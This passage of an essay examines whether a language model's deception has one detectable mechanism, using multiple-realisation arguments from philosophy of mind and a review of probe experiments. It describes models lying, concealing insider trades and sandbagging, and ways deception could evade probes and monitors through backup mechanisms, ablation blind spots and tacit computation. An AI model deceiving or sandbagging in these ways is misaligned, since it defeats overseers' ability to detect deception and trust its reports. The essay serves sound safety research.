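Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued for this using the example of money. Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchanges. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some a signed cheque. Each is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but a physical description covering them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor expected much the same of psychology, since the nervous system may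 well achieve one psychological end by many neurological means. He did not claim to have proved this and thought the evidence would have to settle it.

He also thought he knew why many physiological psychologists disagreed. They were right that every psychological event is a neurological event, but they inferred from this that every kind of psychological event matches a kind of neurological event, which doesn't follow. The same mistake makes premise 2 look more secure than it is.

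### The jade argument

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim takes multiple realisation as given and asks what follows from it. His main example is jade, which is two minerals with dissimilar molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once took it for one. Millions of green samples seem to confirm that jade is green. Suppose every one of those samples turns out to be jadeite. The samples would still be excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but they would provide no evidence about nephrite.

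Kim shows that if evidence about jadeite counted for nephrite, anyone could learn about nephrite, or about anything else, by looking only at jadeite. Observations that confirm that all Fs are G also fit the broader claim that everything that is either F or H is G, whatever H may be. If they confirmed the broader claim, they would also confirm its consequence that all Hs are G.

The same argument applies if we replace "green" with "sets off the probe". A team might test a probe on two thousand deceptive answers, find that it flags nearly all of them, and report that it detects deception. But if the model deceives in two ways, sometimes by trained reflex and sometimes by working out what the user will conclude, and all two thousand answers came from reflexes, then the team has strong evidence about reflexes and none about planned deception. Ten thousand more answers from the same source would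 make the figure for reflexes more precise but would still not test planned deception. Giving both kinds one name, such as "the deception state", would not help either, because, as Kim points out about pain, a simpler expression does not make unlike things alike.

One objection is that this would rule out all learning from examples, because any class can be split in two. Emeralds can be divided into African and non-African, yet green emeralds from Africa are still evidence that emeralds elsewhere are green. Kim replies that emeralds from different continents are alike in the ways that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. Similarly, a probe that detects lies doesn't need to be retested for each day of the week. It is harder to say whether lies in French, or lies at the end of a long conversation, differ in ways that matter from the lies the probe was tested on. Chemists can answer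 such questions about minerals because a mineral's microstructure explains many of its other properties. Interpretability researchers have no comparable classification of what happens inside a model when it deceives.

Kim concluded that psychology would break up into separate theories of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, each with its own physical explanation. A developer can similarly claim only that a probe detects one sort of deception in one model. Even this claim may be too broad. Kim considered the objection that the physical basis of a mental state may change within one individual, through growth or brain injury. He answered that neuroscientists probably have good reason to think members of a species are similar enough for their research to be worthwhile. A developer who retrains a model after validating the probe likewise needs a reason to think the retrained model is similar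 enough for the probe to still work.

McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion outright in *Emergence Unscathed*, and Fodor had already written that physical similarity is irrelevant to how well evidence confirms a generalisation like Gresham's law. Economists do not have to test the law separately for wampum and cheques. It remains puzzling why physically different things should obey the same law. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked while defending his view against Kim.

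Neither Kim's view nor Fodor's gives much help to a developer who relies on a probe. If Kim is right, findings about one realisation of deception do not extend to the others. If Fodor is right, some do, but these are psychological findings, such as that agents deceive more when they expect to profit from it. A probe reads activations, where Fodor expects the realisations to have nothing in common. Anyone defending premise 2 therefore has to deny that deception has several realisations.

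### Whether multiple realisation is rare

Some philosophers would encourage that denial. Polger and Shapiro (2016) doubt that multiple realisation is at all widespread in the cognitive sciences. They argue that its supporters have counted too many physical differences as differences in realisation. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of two watches that do not become different kinds of realisation because one has a slightly longer minute hand. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of *The Multiple Realization Book* likewise says that variation is easy to find but multiple realisation is not.

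According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Polger and Shapiro set four conditions for telling the two apart. Two things must belong to the same kind under one classification and to different kinds under another. The features that put them in different kinds under the second classification must be among those that put them in the same kind under the first. The difference must also be more than the variation that the first classification already allows within the kind. A longer minute hand does not count, because it makes no difference to how a watch keeps time.

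Neural networks can pass this test, at least when researchers build them to. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded some networks that sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and others that look for duplicates, which works because a list of ten with no duplicates must contain all ten numbers. These are different ways of doing the job, whereas two networks that sort in the same way with different weights are more like the two watches.

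Researchers can build such networks, but that does not show that training produces several mechanisms for deception. Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, argue that showing multiple realisation is possible should be harder, not easier, without evidence that it actually occurs. That is a fair demand on anyone who cites green slime against premise 2. But in a safety case the developer makes the universal claim, and so has the burden of supporting it.

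The recipe also requires more difference between two systems than it takes to make a detector fail. Two networks may sort in the same way but store the sorted list along different directions. Polger and Shapiro would presumably count this as one realisation, yet a probe trained on the first network could be useless on the second. Even if genuine multiple realisation is as rare as they think, minor differences like this can be enough to make a probe fail.

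### Separate mechanisms and backup mechanisms

Premise 2 fails most obviously if different kinds of deception have different mechanisms, as in the jade argument. Smith and colleagues assume by default that, at the reflexive levels of deception, each reflex has its own mechanism. If so, a detector that catches the model giving Alice wrong answers may not catch a different trained reflex, let alone a planned deception.

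Mechanisms can also differ between models that behave alike. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". According to Sun and Toneva, earlier researchers found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, use the same circuit for this, while the Pythia family of models uses a different one at every size. A detector validated on one model may therefore not work on another, though this does not contradict premise 2, which concerns a single model.

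A single model may also have a backup mechanism for the same behaviour. Biologists call something similar degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally described in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter DNA sequences specify the same amino acid. In an organism with backups, disabling a gene may have little visible effect because other genes do its job instead.

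Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across backups in the language model GPT-2 small while working out how it completes the sentence about John and Mary (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Several attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent.

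McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled a whole attention layer, a later layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious explanation because it switches off random parts of a network during training.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models and on ordinary text, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Some of it came from a step that rescales all the activations before the output, which barely counts as a second mechanism. These experiments tested grammar and factual recall, so they show that trained models can have backup mechanisms, but not that deception has one.

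Backups are a particular problem when developers both remove a direction and monitor it. Suppose they find a direction that is active in every deceptive answer they have collected, and ablate it in the deployed model. A monitor on that direction will then read zero whatever the model does, so it will miss any deception that continues through a backup. Developers can guard against this by checking whether the model stops deceiving after the ablation. Anthropic's sketch includes such a check, and its hypothetical success would be evidence against backups in the three model organisms, but not in the model the developers want to release.

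### Small contributions and harmless parts

A mechanism may also be spread across many parts, each with an effect too small to notice. Thousands of genetic variants influence human height, nearly all of them very slightly, so a search for *the* gene for tallness would fail even though height is highly heritable.

Suppose that each of 100 independent features in a model averages 0 on honest answers and 0.3 on deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A detector that reads one feature, with a threshold of 0.15, flags 56 per cent of the deceptive answers and 44 per cent of the honest ones, which is little better than chance. The sum of all 100 features averages 0 on honest answers and 30 on deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A detector that reads the sum, with a threshold of 15, flags 93 per cent of the deceptive answers and 7 per cent of the honest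 ones.

So a researcher who checks a dictionary one feature at a time could miss this mechanism, while a probe trained on labelled examples could find it. But the probe depends on the same features contributing every time. If each deceptive act raised a different ten of the hundred features by 0.3, the sum would rise by only 3, and the detector based on the sum would be back at 56 per cent.

Features that are each harmless can also be harmful in combination. One example is deception in the narrower sense of stating something one believes is false. Suppose one feature is 1 when a coding model writes that its tests passed and 0 when it writes that they failed. Another is 1 when the model believes the tests passed and 0 when it believes they failed. Both features are useful, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to either.

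| The model writes that the tests passed | The model takes them to have passed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Honest |
| 0 | 0 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 | Dishonest |
| 0 | 1 | Dishonest |

If the four cases are equally common, the average honest answer and the average dishonest answer are both (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting one average from the other to build a probe gives (0, 0), which has no direction. No other weighting of the two features works either. With weights a and b, the honest answers score a + b and 0, and the dishonest ones score a and b. Both pairs add up to a + b, so the dishonest answers cannot both score higher than the honest ones.

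The answer is dishonest if exactly one of the two features is 1, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). A probe can still succeed if the network itself computes the mismatch and represents it as another feature, as some networks may well do. Otherwise the researcher has to think of comparing the two features and use a detector that does so. The same problem is behind the warning in Anthropic's sketch that a feature may be harmful or harmless depending on the circuit it belongs to.

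### Behaviour with no representation of its own

In all these cases, the model contains something that a good enough detector could find. Smith and colleagues argue that deception can be detected only if a model's internals are consistent, at some level, from one deceptive act to the next. Similarly, interrogation works to the extent that lying makes people stressed, although a person can lie without stress.

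Deception would be easiest to detect if some feature had to activate whenever the model deceived, whether or not that feature caused the deception. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them, would be one useful input to a lie detector. Smith and colleagues also note that current models mostly write out their plans when they deceive in complicated ways, which gives a monitor something consistent to read without looking inside the model.

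At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is a huge table of stored responses. The program converts each question into a hash, an arbitrary-looking code, and returns the response stored under that code. Judged from outside, some of the responses might count as strategic deception. But nothing about the codes distinguishes the lies, so a classifier trained on the codes of some lies could not identify the others. An examiner who knew the right answers could still identify the lies, but detection would then depend on the examiner's knowledge and would fail wherever the examiner didn't know the answer.

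Nobody could build a convincing model this way. Smith and colleagues point out that a table of every possible output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for every possible input would take orders of magnitude more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. They use the table only as an illustration, but add that a system could work partly by looking up stored outputs.

Their more realistic example is a chess program. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way to open a line of attack for a piece behind it. A program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations might make discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them. Yet it need not contain anything that represents a discovered attack. Each time, the search finds that a certain move leads to better positions, and the move happens to be a discovered attack. An inspector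 could correctly report that the program has no discovered-attack feature, even though it regularly makes discovered attacks.

Smith and colleagues call such a pattern tacit, and say that deception could be tacit too if a model compared possible replies by their results and the best-scoring replies were often misleading. They consider this exact mechanism not very plausible in language models, but use it to show that a regular pattern of behaviour does not require a shared internal cause. A model that reasoned in its activations instead of in written words might be somewhat similar to the chess program, but they make no confident prediction without evidence on such models.

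Smith had developed the idea in his 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis. He distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions from the strong claim that their whole computation consists of such directions. He considers the weak claim well supported but thinks finding more directions does little to confirm the strong one. Anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing its features must also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Smith's counterexample is a variable that counts the steps of some internal procedure. It would have a clear role in the computation but would correspond to nothing in the text, so a researcher who read only the passages that activated it might never work out what it was for.

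The distinction between explicit and tacit representation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may know how a knight moves by consulting a stored rule, or may have a collection of habits that together produce only legal knight moves. Animals behave much as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, though few people would look for a representation of that goal in a bacterium. Smith's most developed example is AlphaZero, a program that chooses chess moves by combining a neural network with a search. Researchers can read some evaluations of the position from the network. But if the program chose a move because a search 200 moves deep rated it higher, the reasons may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system.

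Smith grants that some variable presumably records which move the program chose. A detector could look for that variable, but it would find only the decision, which anyone can see on the board. Similarly, a variable that recorded which sentence a model was about to write would not show whether the sentence was meant to mislead.

Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model, and he accepts that models represent many interesting things explicitly. But he objects to treating a search for features as an exhaustive guarantee. Tacit deception would be the worst case for a negative finding, because there would be no separate sign to find. It also has the least evidence behind it, whereas researchers have observed backup mechanisms in real language models, as well as differences in mechanism between them.

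### Many explanations of one network

Even when a network has only one mechanism, researchers may be unable to settle on one explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. They defined a circuit as any part of the network that still connects the inputs to the output, and ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

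Next, they interpreted each circuit by reading its neurons as simple logic gates, such as AND and OR. A reading counted as valid if the gates matched the neurons' activations consistently from layer to layer. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid readings, for a total of more than 45,000.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, meaning that changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by the field's usual standards the network was running both.

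When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these are toy networks, very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears with scale should show why.

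These numbers alone do not show that premise 2 is false, because many explanations can fit even when there is only one mechanism. Suppose a network has one working part and three idle neurons. A researcher can include or leave out each idle neuron without affecting the result, so 2³ = 8 circuits pass the test, although the network has only one mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may be real alternatives, since two circuits that each suffice and share no neurons would amount to a backup, but the count alone does not show how many are.

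Having several mechanisms also affects a negative finding differently from having several explanations of one mechanism. A researcher may understand one of a model's mechanisms for deception perfectly and still miss the others. If the model has only one mechanism but many acceptable explanations of it, premise 2 may be true, and a detector based on any of the explanations will work as long as they all agree about which activations accompany deception. But they could agree on every tested input and disagree on an untested one, which mainly threatens premise 3, that the detector picks up the sign wherever it occurs.

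Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. They suggest choosing between decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, which makes their own results somewhat less worrying. But a developer's purpose here is to predict what a model will do on untested inputs, and success on tested inputs is weaker evidence for that.

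To count mechanisms, we need a way to tell whether two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they approximate. They take two networks, make a variant of each by altering components that play no part in the task, and measure how closely the internal representations match, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks work in the same way, each should be no closer to its own variant than to the other network. The score is 1 when a network is equally likely to be closer to its own variant or to the other network, and 0 when it is always closer to its own variant.

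Sun and Toneva tested the method on their list-checking networks, using 100 variants of each of six designs. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high. Pairs with different designs averaged 0.43 when both relied on sorting and 0.01 when one relied on sorting and the other on finding duplicates, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity. On the sentence about John and Mary, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies of the circuits, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

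The method can also compare two tasks within one model. Sun and Toneva found that the way GPT-2 identifies parts of speech is more like the way it predicts closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation than the way it makes predictions in general. Researchers might compare two sorts of deception in the same way, which would directly test premise 2 for that pair. They would first have to know which components the model uses for at least one of them, and they could compare only the sorts they had already collected.

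## Experiments with deception detectors

Researchers can test premise 2, the claim that all of a model's deception depends on one detectable mechanism, by training a detector on one kind of deception and trying it on another. Most experiments so far use probes, and most produce the deception by telling the model to lie. Some of the probes detect deception quite unlike their training data, while others do worse than guessing.

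### A probe trained on pretence

The best-known success is in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method and describes it in detail. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then supply the reply themselves, using the same factual statement in both cases, and train a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The probe never receives the last five tokens of the reply, so it might get "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the statement true or false.

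Nothing in this training data resembles a scheme, but Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on much more complex cases. These included a model that trades on inside information and hides it, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The activations of a model told to play a liar and those of a model covering up a trade apparently had something in common, as we would expect if premise 2 were true.

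A developer who wants to use the probe has to set a threshold for flagging replies as deceptive. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives the original result as at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies caught, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of honest replies were wrongly flagged. Its replication found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting this reduced the share caught to 73.2 per cent. The correction does not change the AUCs, which do not depend on the threshold.

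False alarms are a more serious problem for premise 2. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that Parrack and colleagues later found such probes flagging fiction and role-play. Levy concluded in 2024 that related classifiers mostly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A probe like that would flag a trader's cover story because it is invented, but it would also flag a bedtime story, and it might miss a model that misled its user with carefully selected facts.

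### Why transfer is hard to interpret

A small example shows how a probe's results can be misleading. Suppose one mechanism for deception raises a model's first activation by 1, a second raises the third activation by 1, and any instruction to play a liar raises the second activation by 3. A researcher trains a probe on instructed lies that use the first mechanism. Honest replies average (0, 0, 0) and these lies average (1, 3, 0), so the probe's score is the first activation plus three times the second. The lies score 10, and the researcher sets the threshold at 5.

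| New case | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie through the other mechanism | (0, 3, 1) | 9 | Flagged |
| Uninstructed lie through the same mechanism | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Missed |
| Honest reply from a model told to play a liar | (0, 3, 0) | 9 | Flagged |

The probe mostly responds to the instruction, so it transfers to deception that uses a different mechanism but fails to transfer to another case of the same mechanism. Whether a probe transfers between two kinds of deception therefore doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. To learn about mechanisms, researchers have to change the deception while keeping the instructions, style and topic fixed, or compare honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt.

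The same caution applies to Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies in six scenarios that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Some of its models are prompted to lie, and others lie because of their training. According to *Did you lie?*, Kretschmar and colleagues tested activation probes and detectors that classify a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie. In many settings, both types had a balanced accuracy near chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so a detector that flags everything scores 50 per cent.

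This result is a bad sign for deploying these detectors unchanged. But a detector can rank the replies in a new scenario correctly and still score 50 per cent if all the scores fall on the same side of a threshold set elsewhere. The labels may also be wrong for the models trained to lie. As Smith and colleagues argued, such a model may not hold the beliefs it supposedly contradicts, in which case a lie detector is right not to flag its replies. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) keeps the benchmark's style of probe and tests omission, fabrication and exaggeration separately.

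### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

Natarajan and colleagues make the most direct case that deception is several things. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, and ten datasets that included sandbagging, a game in which the model must convince a user of something, and five sets from the MASK honesty test. The probe made with the original pair of instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689, but its results were very uneven. It scored 0.984 on the convincing game but only 0.518 on sandbagging, where the earlier probe, on a different model, had done well. On MASK questions about known facts it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

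Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what determines how well a probe works, varying the pair of instructions, the training facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUC, and the choice of training facts for only 2.5 per cent. A repeat on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0 and 4.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But in this method only the instruction differs between the honest and deceptive training cases, so the choice of instructions would probably account for most of the variation even if the probes detected something else about them, such as a request to play a part.

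Next, they wrote instructions for sixteen types of deception from a 1991 classification. For a white lie, the model should spare the user's feelings; for concealment, it should omit relevant context or hide how it knows things. They trained a probe for each type and took the best one for each dataset, which raised the mean AUC to 0.797. When they used a single probe for every dataset, chosen on held-out examples from three of them, the mean was 0.721. The largest gain was on the MASK facts, where the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

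One MASK case suggests why the original probe did so badly there. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe classifies truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

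### Choosing the best of many probes

The figure of 0.797 overstates how well a probe would work in deployment. Natarajan and colleagues call it an oracle because they tested every probe on each dataset and used the correct labels to choose the best one, and someone monitoring a deployed model has no such labels.

Choosing the best-scoring probe for each dataset would raise the score even if deception were uniform. Suppose sixteen probes each have a true AUC of 0.70, and the limited number of test replies adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the sixteen results is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.75. Across ten datasets, different probes would win and matching probes to datasets would appear to add 0.05, although no probe was better suited to any dataset than the others. The effect is smaller if the probes make errors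 on the same replies, which they probably do, and larger on small datasets, such as the one of the ten that has only 54 replies.

However, chance cannot explain all of the gain. Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, whereas a randomly chosen probe would do so 6.25 per cent of the time. The results varied widely by dataset. On one set of instructed lies the same probe won every time, while on one of the MASK sets the probes' rankings on the two halves were almost independent.

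The split removes the effect of luck on individual replies, but both halves still share the dataset's other features. If a MASK set is full of spokespeople, a probe that happens to work well on spokespeople will score best on both halves. That advantage would be real and useful, but it wouldn't show that spokespeople deceive through a separate mechanism.

Natarajan and colleagues therefore also made new test data for each type, using instructions worded differently from those in training. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the original probe on 12. So the probes do pick up something specific to a type. But instructions produced these lies too, so the probes may be responding partly to similarities between the training and test instructions. Many of the non-matching probes also scored highly on evasion, hoaxes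 and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

The researchers tried to count the underlying mechanisms by grouping probes whose scores rose and fell together. The sixteen probes fell into four groups. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one group, with an average correlation of 0.85. The counterfeits probe was in a group by itself, although its instruction to make up fake sources or evidence is nearly the same as the forgery probe's instruction to fabricate details or evidence. Since these two probes fell into different groups while white lies and forgery shared one, the groups may reflect the wording of the instructions as much as different ways of deceiving.

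The experiments show that a probe trained on one pair of instructions is a poor general detector of deception in this model. Every probe was trained on a single pair, so the experiments don't show whether one trained on many kinds of deception would do better.

### Features with the right labels

In Anthropic's sketch of a safety case, the developers choose which features to monitor largely by their labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features chosen this way while models told easily recognisable lies. It adapted a party game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model reads a transcript of five rounds, learns that it is the leader, and has to answer players who ask directly which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a few times and the prompt told them to play ruthlessly.

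DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined a Gemma model using a published dictionary of features that a language model had labelled. One feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably during the lies. Four others stayed inactive during most of the lies, although their labels mentioned deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news.

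The researchers also steered more than a hundred features in Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game with snails and slugs. Turning the features with labels about deception all the way down or up did not stop the model from calling itself a snail when it led the slugs, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent, and turning up a feature for people falling for tricks induced lies in response to prompts that otherwise produced none.

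The inactive features may have had misleading labels. A feature that fires on news reports about misinformation may represent the topic of misinformation, and so might not fire on a lie like "I am a Liberal", which isn't about lying. The secrecy feature that fired reliably is also ambiguous, because the whole prompt is about secret roles. A useful control would check whether it also fires when the model admits which side it is on.

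The steering results also need care, because turning down a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. If the features in Llama were as inactive as those in Gemma, suppressing them could not have stopped the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels are wrong or the deception comes from computations spread over many features. Either way, an inactive feature labelled "deception" is very weak evidence that a model is honest. This undermines one way of searching for the mechanism, but we can infer little from it about how many mechanisms there are.

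In a second test they used 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activity between replies that made the trade and replies that refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in data. A model can trade or refuse honestly, so the comparison did not isolate deception.

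### One direction, several, or something else

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared four hypotheses about how models represent deception. The representation might be a single direction, a subspace (several directions that can combine freely), or a cone (directions that combine only in positive amounts, so the opposite of a deceptive direction isn't deceptive). Or the probes might be responding to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. A model told to lie has many wrong answers to choose from, so it might be less certain of its next token.

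Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using three datasets of 2,000 examples each. The datasets covered false answers to factual questions, role-play that calls for deception, and MASK cases in which a model contradicts its estimated belief.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | A probe trained on any dataset has an AUC of at least 0.90 on the others | No probe reached this |
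| Subspace | Several dimensions beat one, and some components of the activations are larger than chance | The first part held and the second did not |
| Cone | The directions are one-sided | Kumar could not test this |
| Entropy | Scores correlate above 0.8 with entropy, and removing its effect lowers the AUC by more than 0.10 | The highest correlation was 0.454 and the largest drop 0.004 |

The entropy result shows that these probes don't detect entropy. The other results are harder to interpret. Kumar tested whether one direction was enough by reducing the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A probe using only the first component had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Kumar takes this as decisive evidence against a single direction.

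The first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. Suppose one activation ranges from −10 to 10 depending on the topic of the question, and another is 0 for honest replies and 1 for deceptive ones. The first component follows the topic, so a probe limited to it does no better than chance, even though the second activation alone separates the replies perfectly. Kumar's ordinary probe, which scores each reply along a single learned direction, had an AUC of at least 0.998 on the factual dataset, so one direction was enough within that dataset.

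To search for components larger than chance, Kumar randomly flipped the signs of the differences between deceptive and honest activations, then checked whether the real components were larger than the flipped ones. None was, and Kumar infers that deception consists of many weak features. But flipping a difference of (3, 1) gives (−3, −1), which lies on the same line and is just as far from zero. The flipped data therefore spread along that line at least as much as the real data, so the test could hardly have found a component even if every difference had pointed the same way. The cone hypothesis, which Kumar left undecided because of this test, remains open.

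The probes' poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against one universal direction. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on MASK, and the probe trained on MASK had an AUC of 0.402 on factual questions. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on factual questions but 0.222 on MASK. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.874 on factual questions and 0.854 on MASK.

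If two kinds of deception had nothing in common and a probe trained on one responded to nothing else, its AUC on the other should be near 0.5. An AUC of 0.147 is far below that, and reversing the probe's scores would give 0.853, so the probe must be responding to something that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. That could be reply length, if lies were longer than honest replies in one dataset and shorter in the other. The worst failures therefore look more like accidents of the training data than like separate mechanisms.

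Kumar also tested whether a probe trained at the best layer for one dataset might fail on the other because the other dataset needs a different layer. Retraining at that layer made no improvement on average, but the averages are doubtful. Kumar's summary gives a mean AUC of 0.602 for transfer in the largest model before retraining, while the six results for the same condition average 0.418.

The probes' success within a dataset may also have little to do with lying. In the factual dataset, 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" replies gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored these just like the successful lies, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state of being under a deceptive instruction. That state might include an intention to deceive, or it might only be a trace of the prompt.

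Kumar asked the models to answer like a pirate, a robot or a poet, among other styles, and the largest model's probe fell to a mean AUC of 0.485. A new probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others, which Kumar credits to the more varied training data. But Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. Most of the recovery therefore came from the change of layer. The layer 27 result alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model represents lies told in a pirate's style differently from plain ones.

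### A signature across models and languages

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) argues that deception has a shared signature. Lies are usually also wrong, so comparing them with honest answers can confuse deception with error. To address this, Nyoma first trained a small GPT-2 model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared and correctly otherwise. A second model learned only the wrong answers, so it presumably had no conflicting truth to hide. If the two models differ internally while giving the same wrong answer, wrongness alone cannot explain the difference.

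Nyoma measured how much of the activity lies outside its eight strongest directions. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the strengths of the directions in descending order, the measure is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …).

It was more than twice as high for the triggered lies as for the other model's wrong answers. Nyoma calls this a conflict signature and attributes it to a model that represents the truth but outputs something else.

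The trigger is a problem for this reading because only the deceptive prompts contain it and the measure is sensitive to length. A text has at most as many such directions as it has tokens. If the directions were equally strong, the measure would be 2/10 (0.20) for ten tokens and 4/12 (0.33) for twelve. Nyoma later tested the effect of length in a different model by padding the honest prompts with repeated filler until they were as long as the lies. The lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, although the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. Repeated filler adds little variety, so it may not affect the measure as much as an instruction of the same length would.

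The stronger evidence for a shared signature comes from probes. Activations in different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. This expresses every model's activations in the same 48 coordinates, so a probe trained on one model's lies could score another model's lies.

Nyoma used 24 facts and three small models from different families (Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2). Probes transferred between families with a mean AUC of 0.933. The mean fell to 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lie also changed, from a role-play to a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. In Qwen2.5, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

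The probes may have been detecting prompt length here too, and the controls gave mixed results. Padding the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones left transfer between languages at 1.000 and transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 between 0.87 and 0.90. But transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed, in one case falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so Nyoma could not tell whether length had explained the original transfer or the padding had distorted the test.

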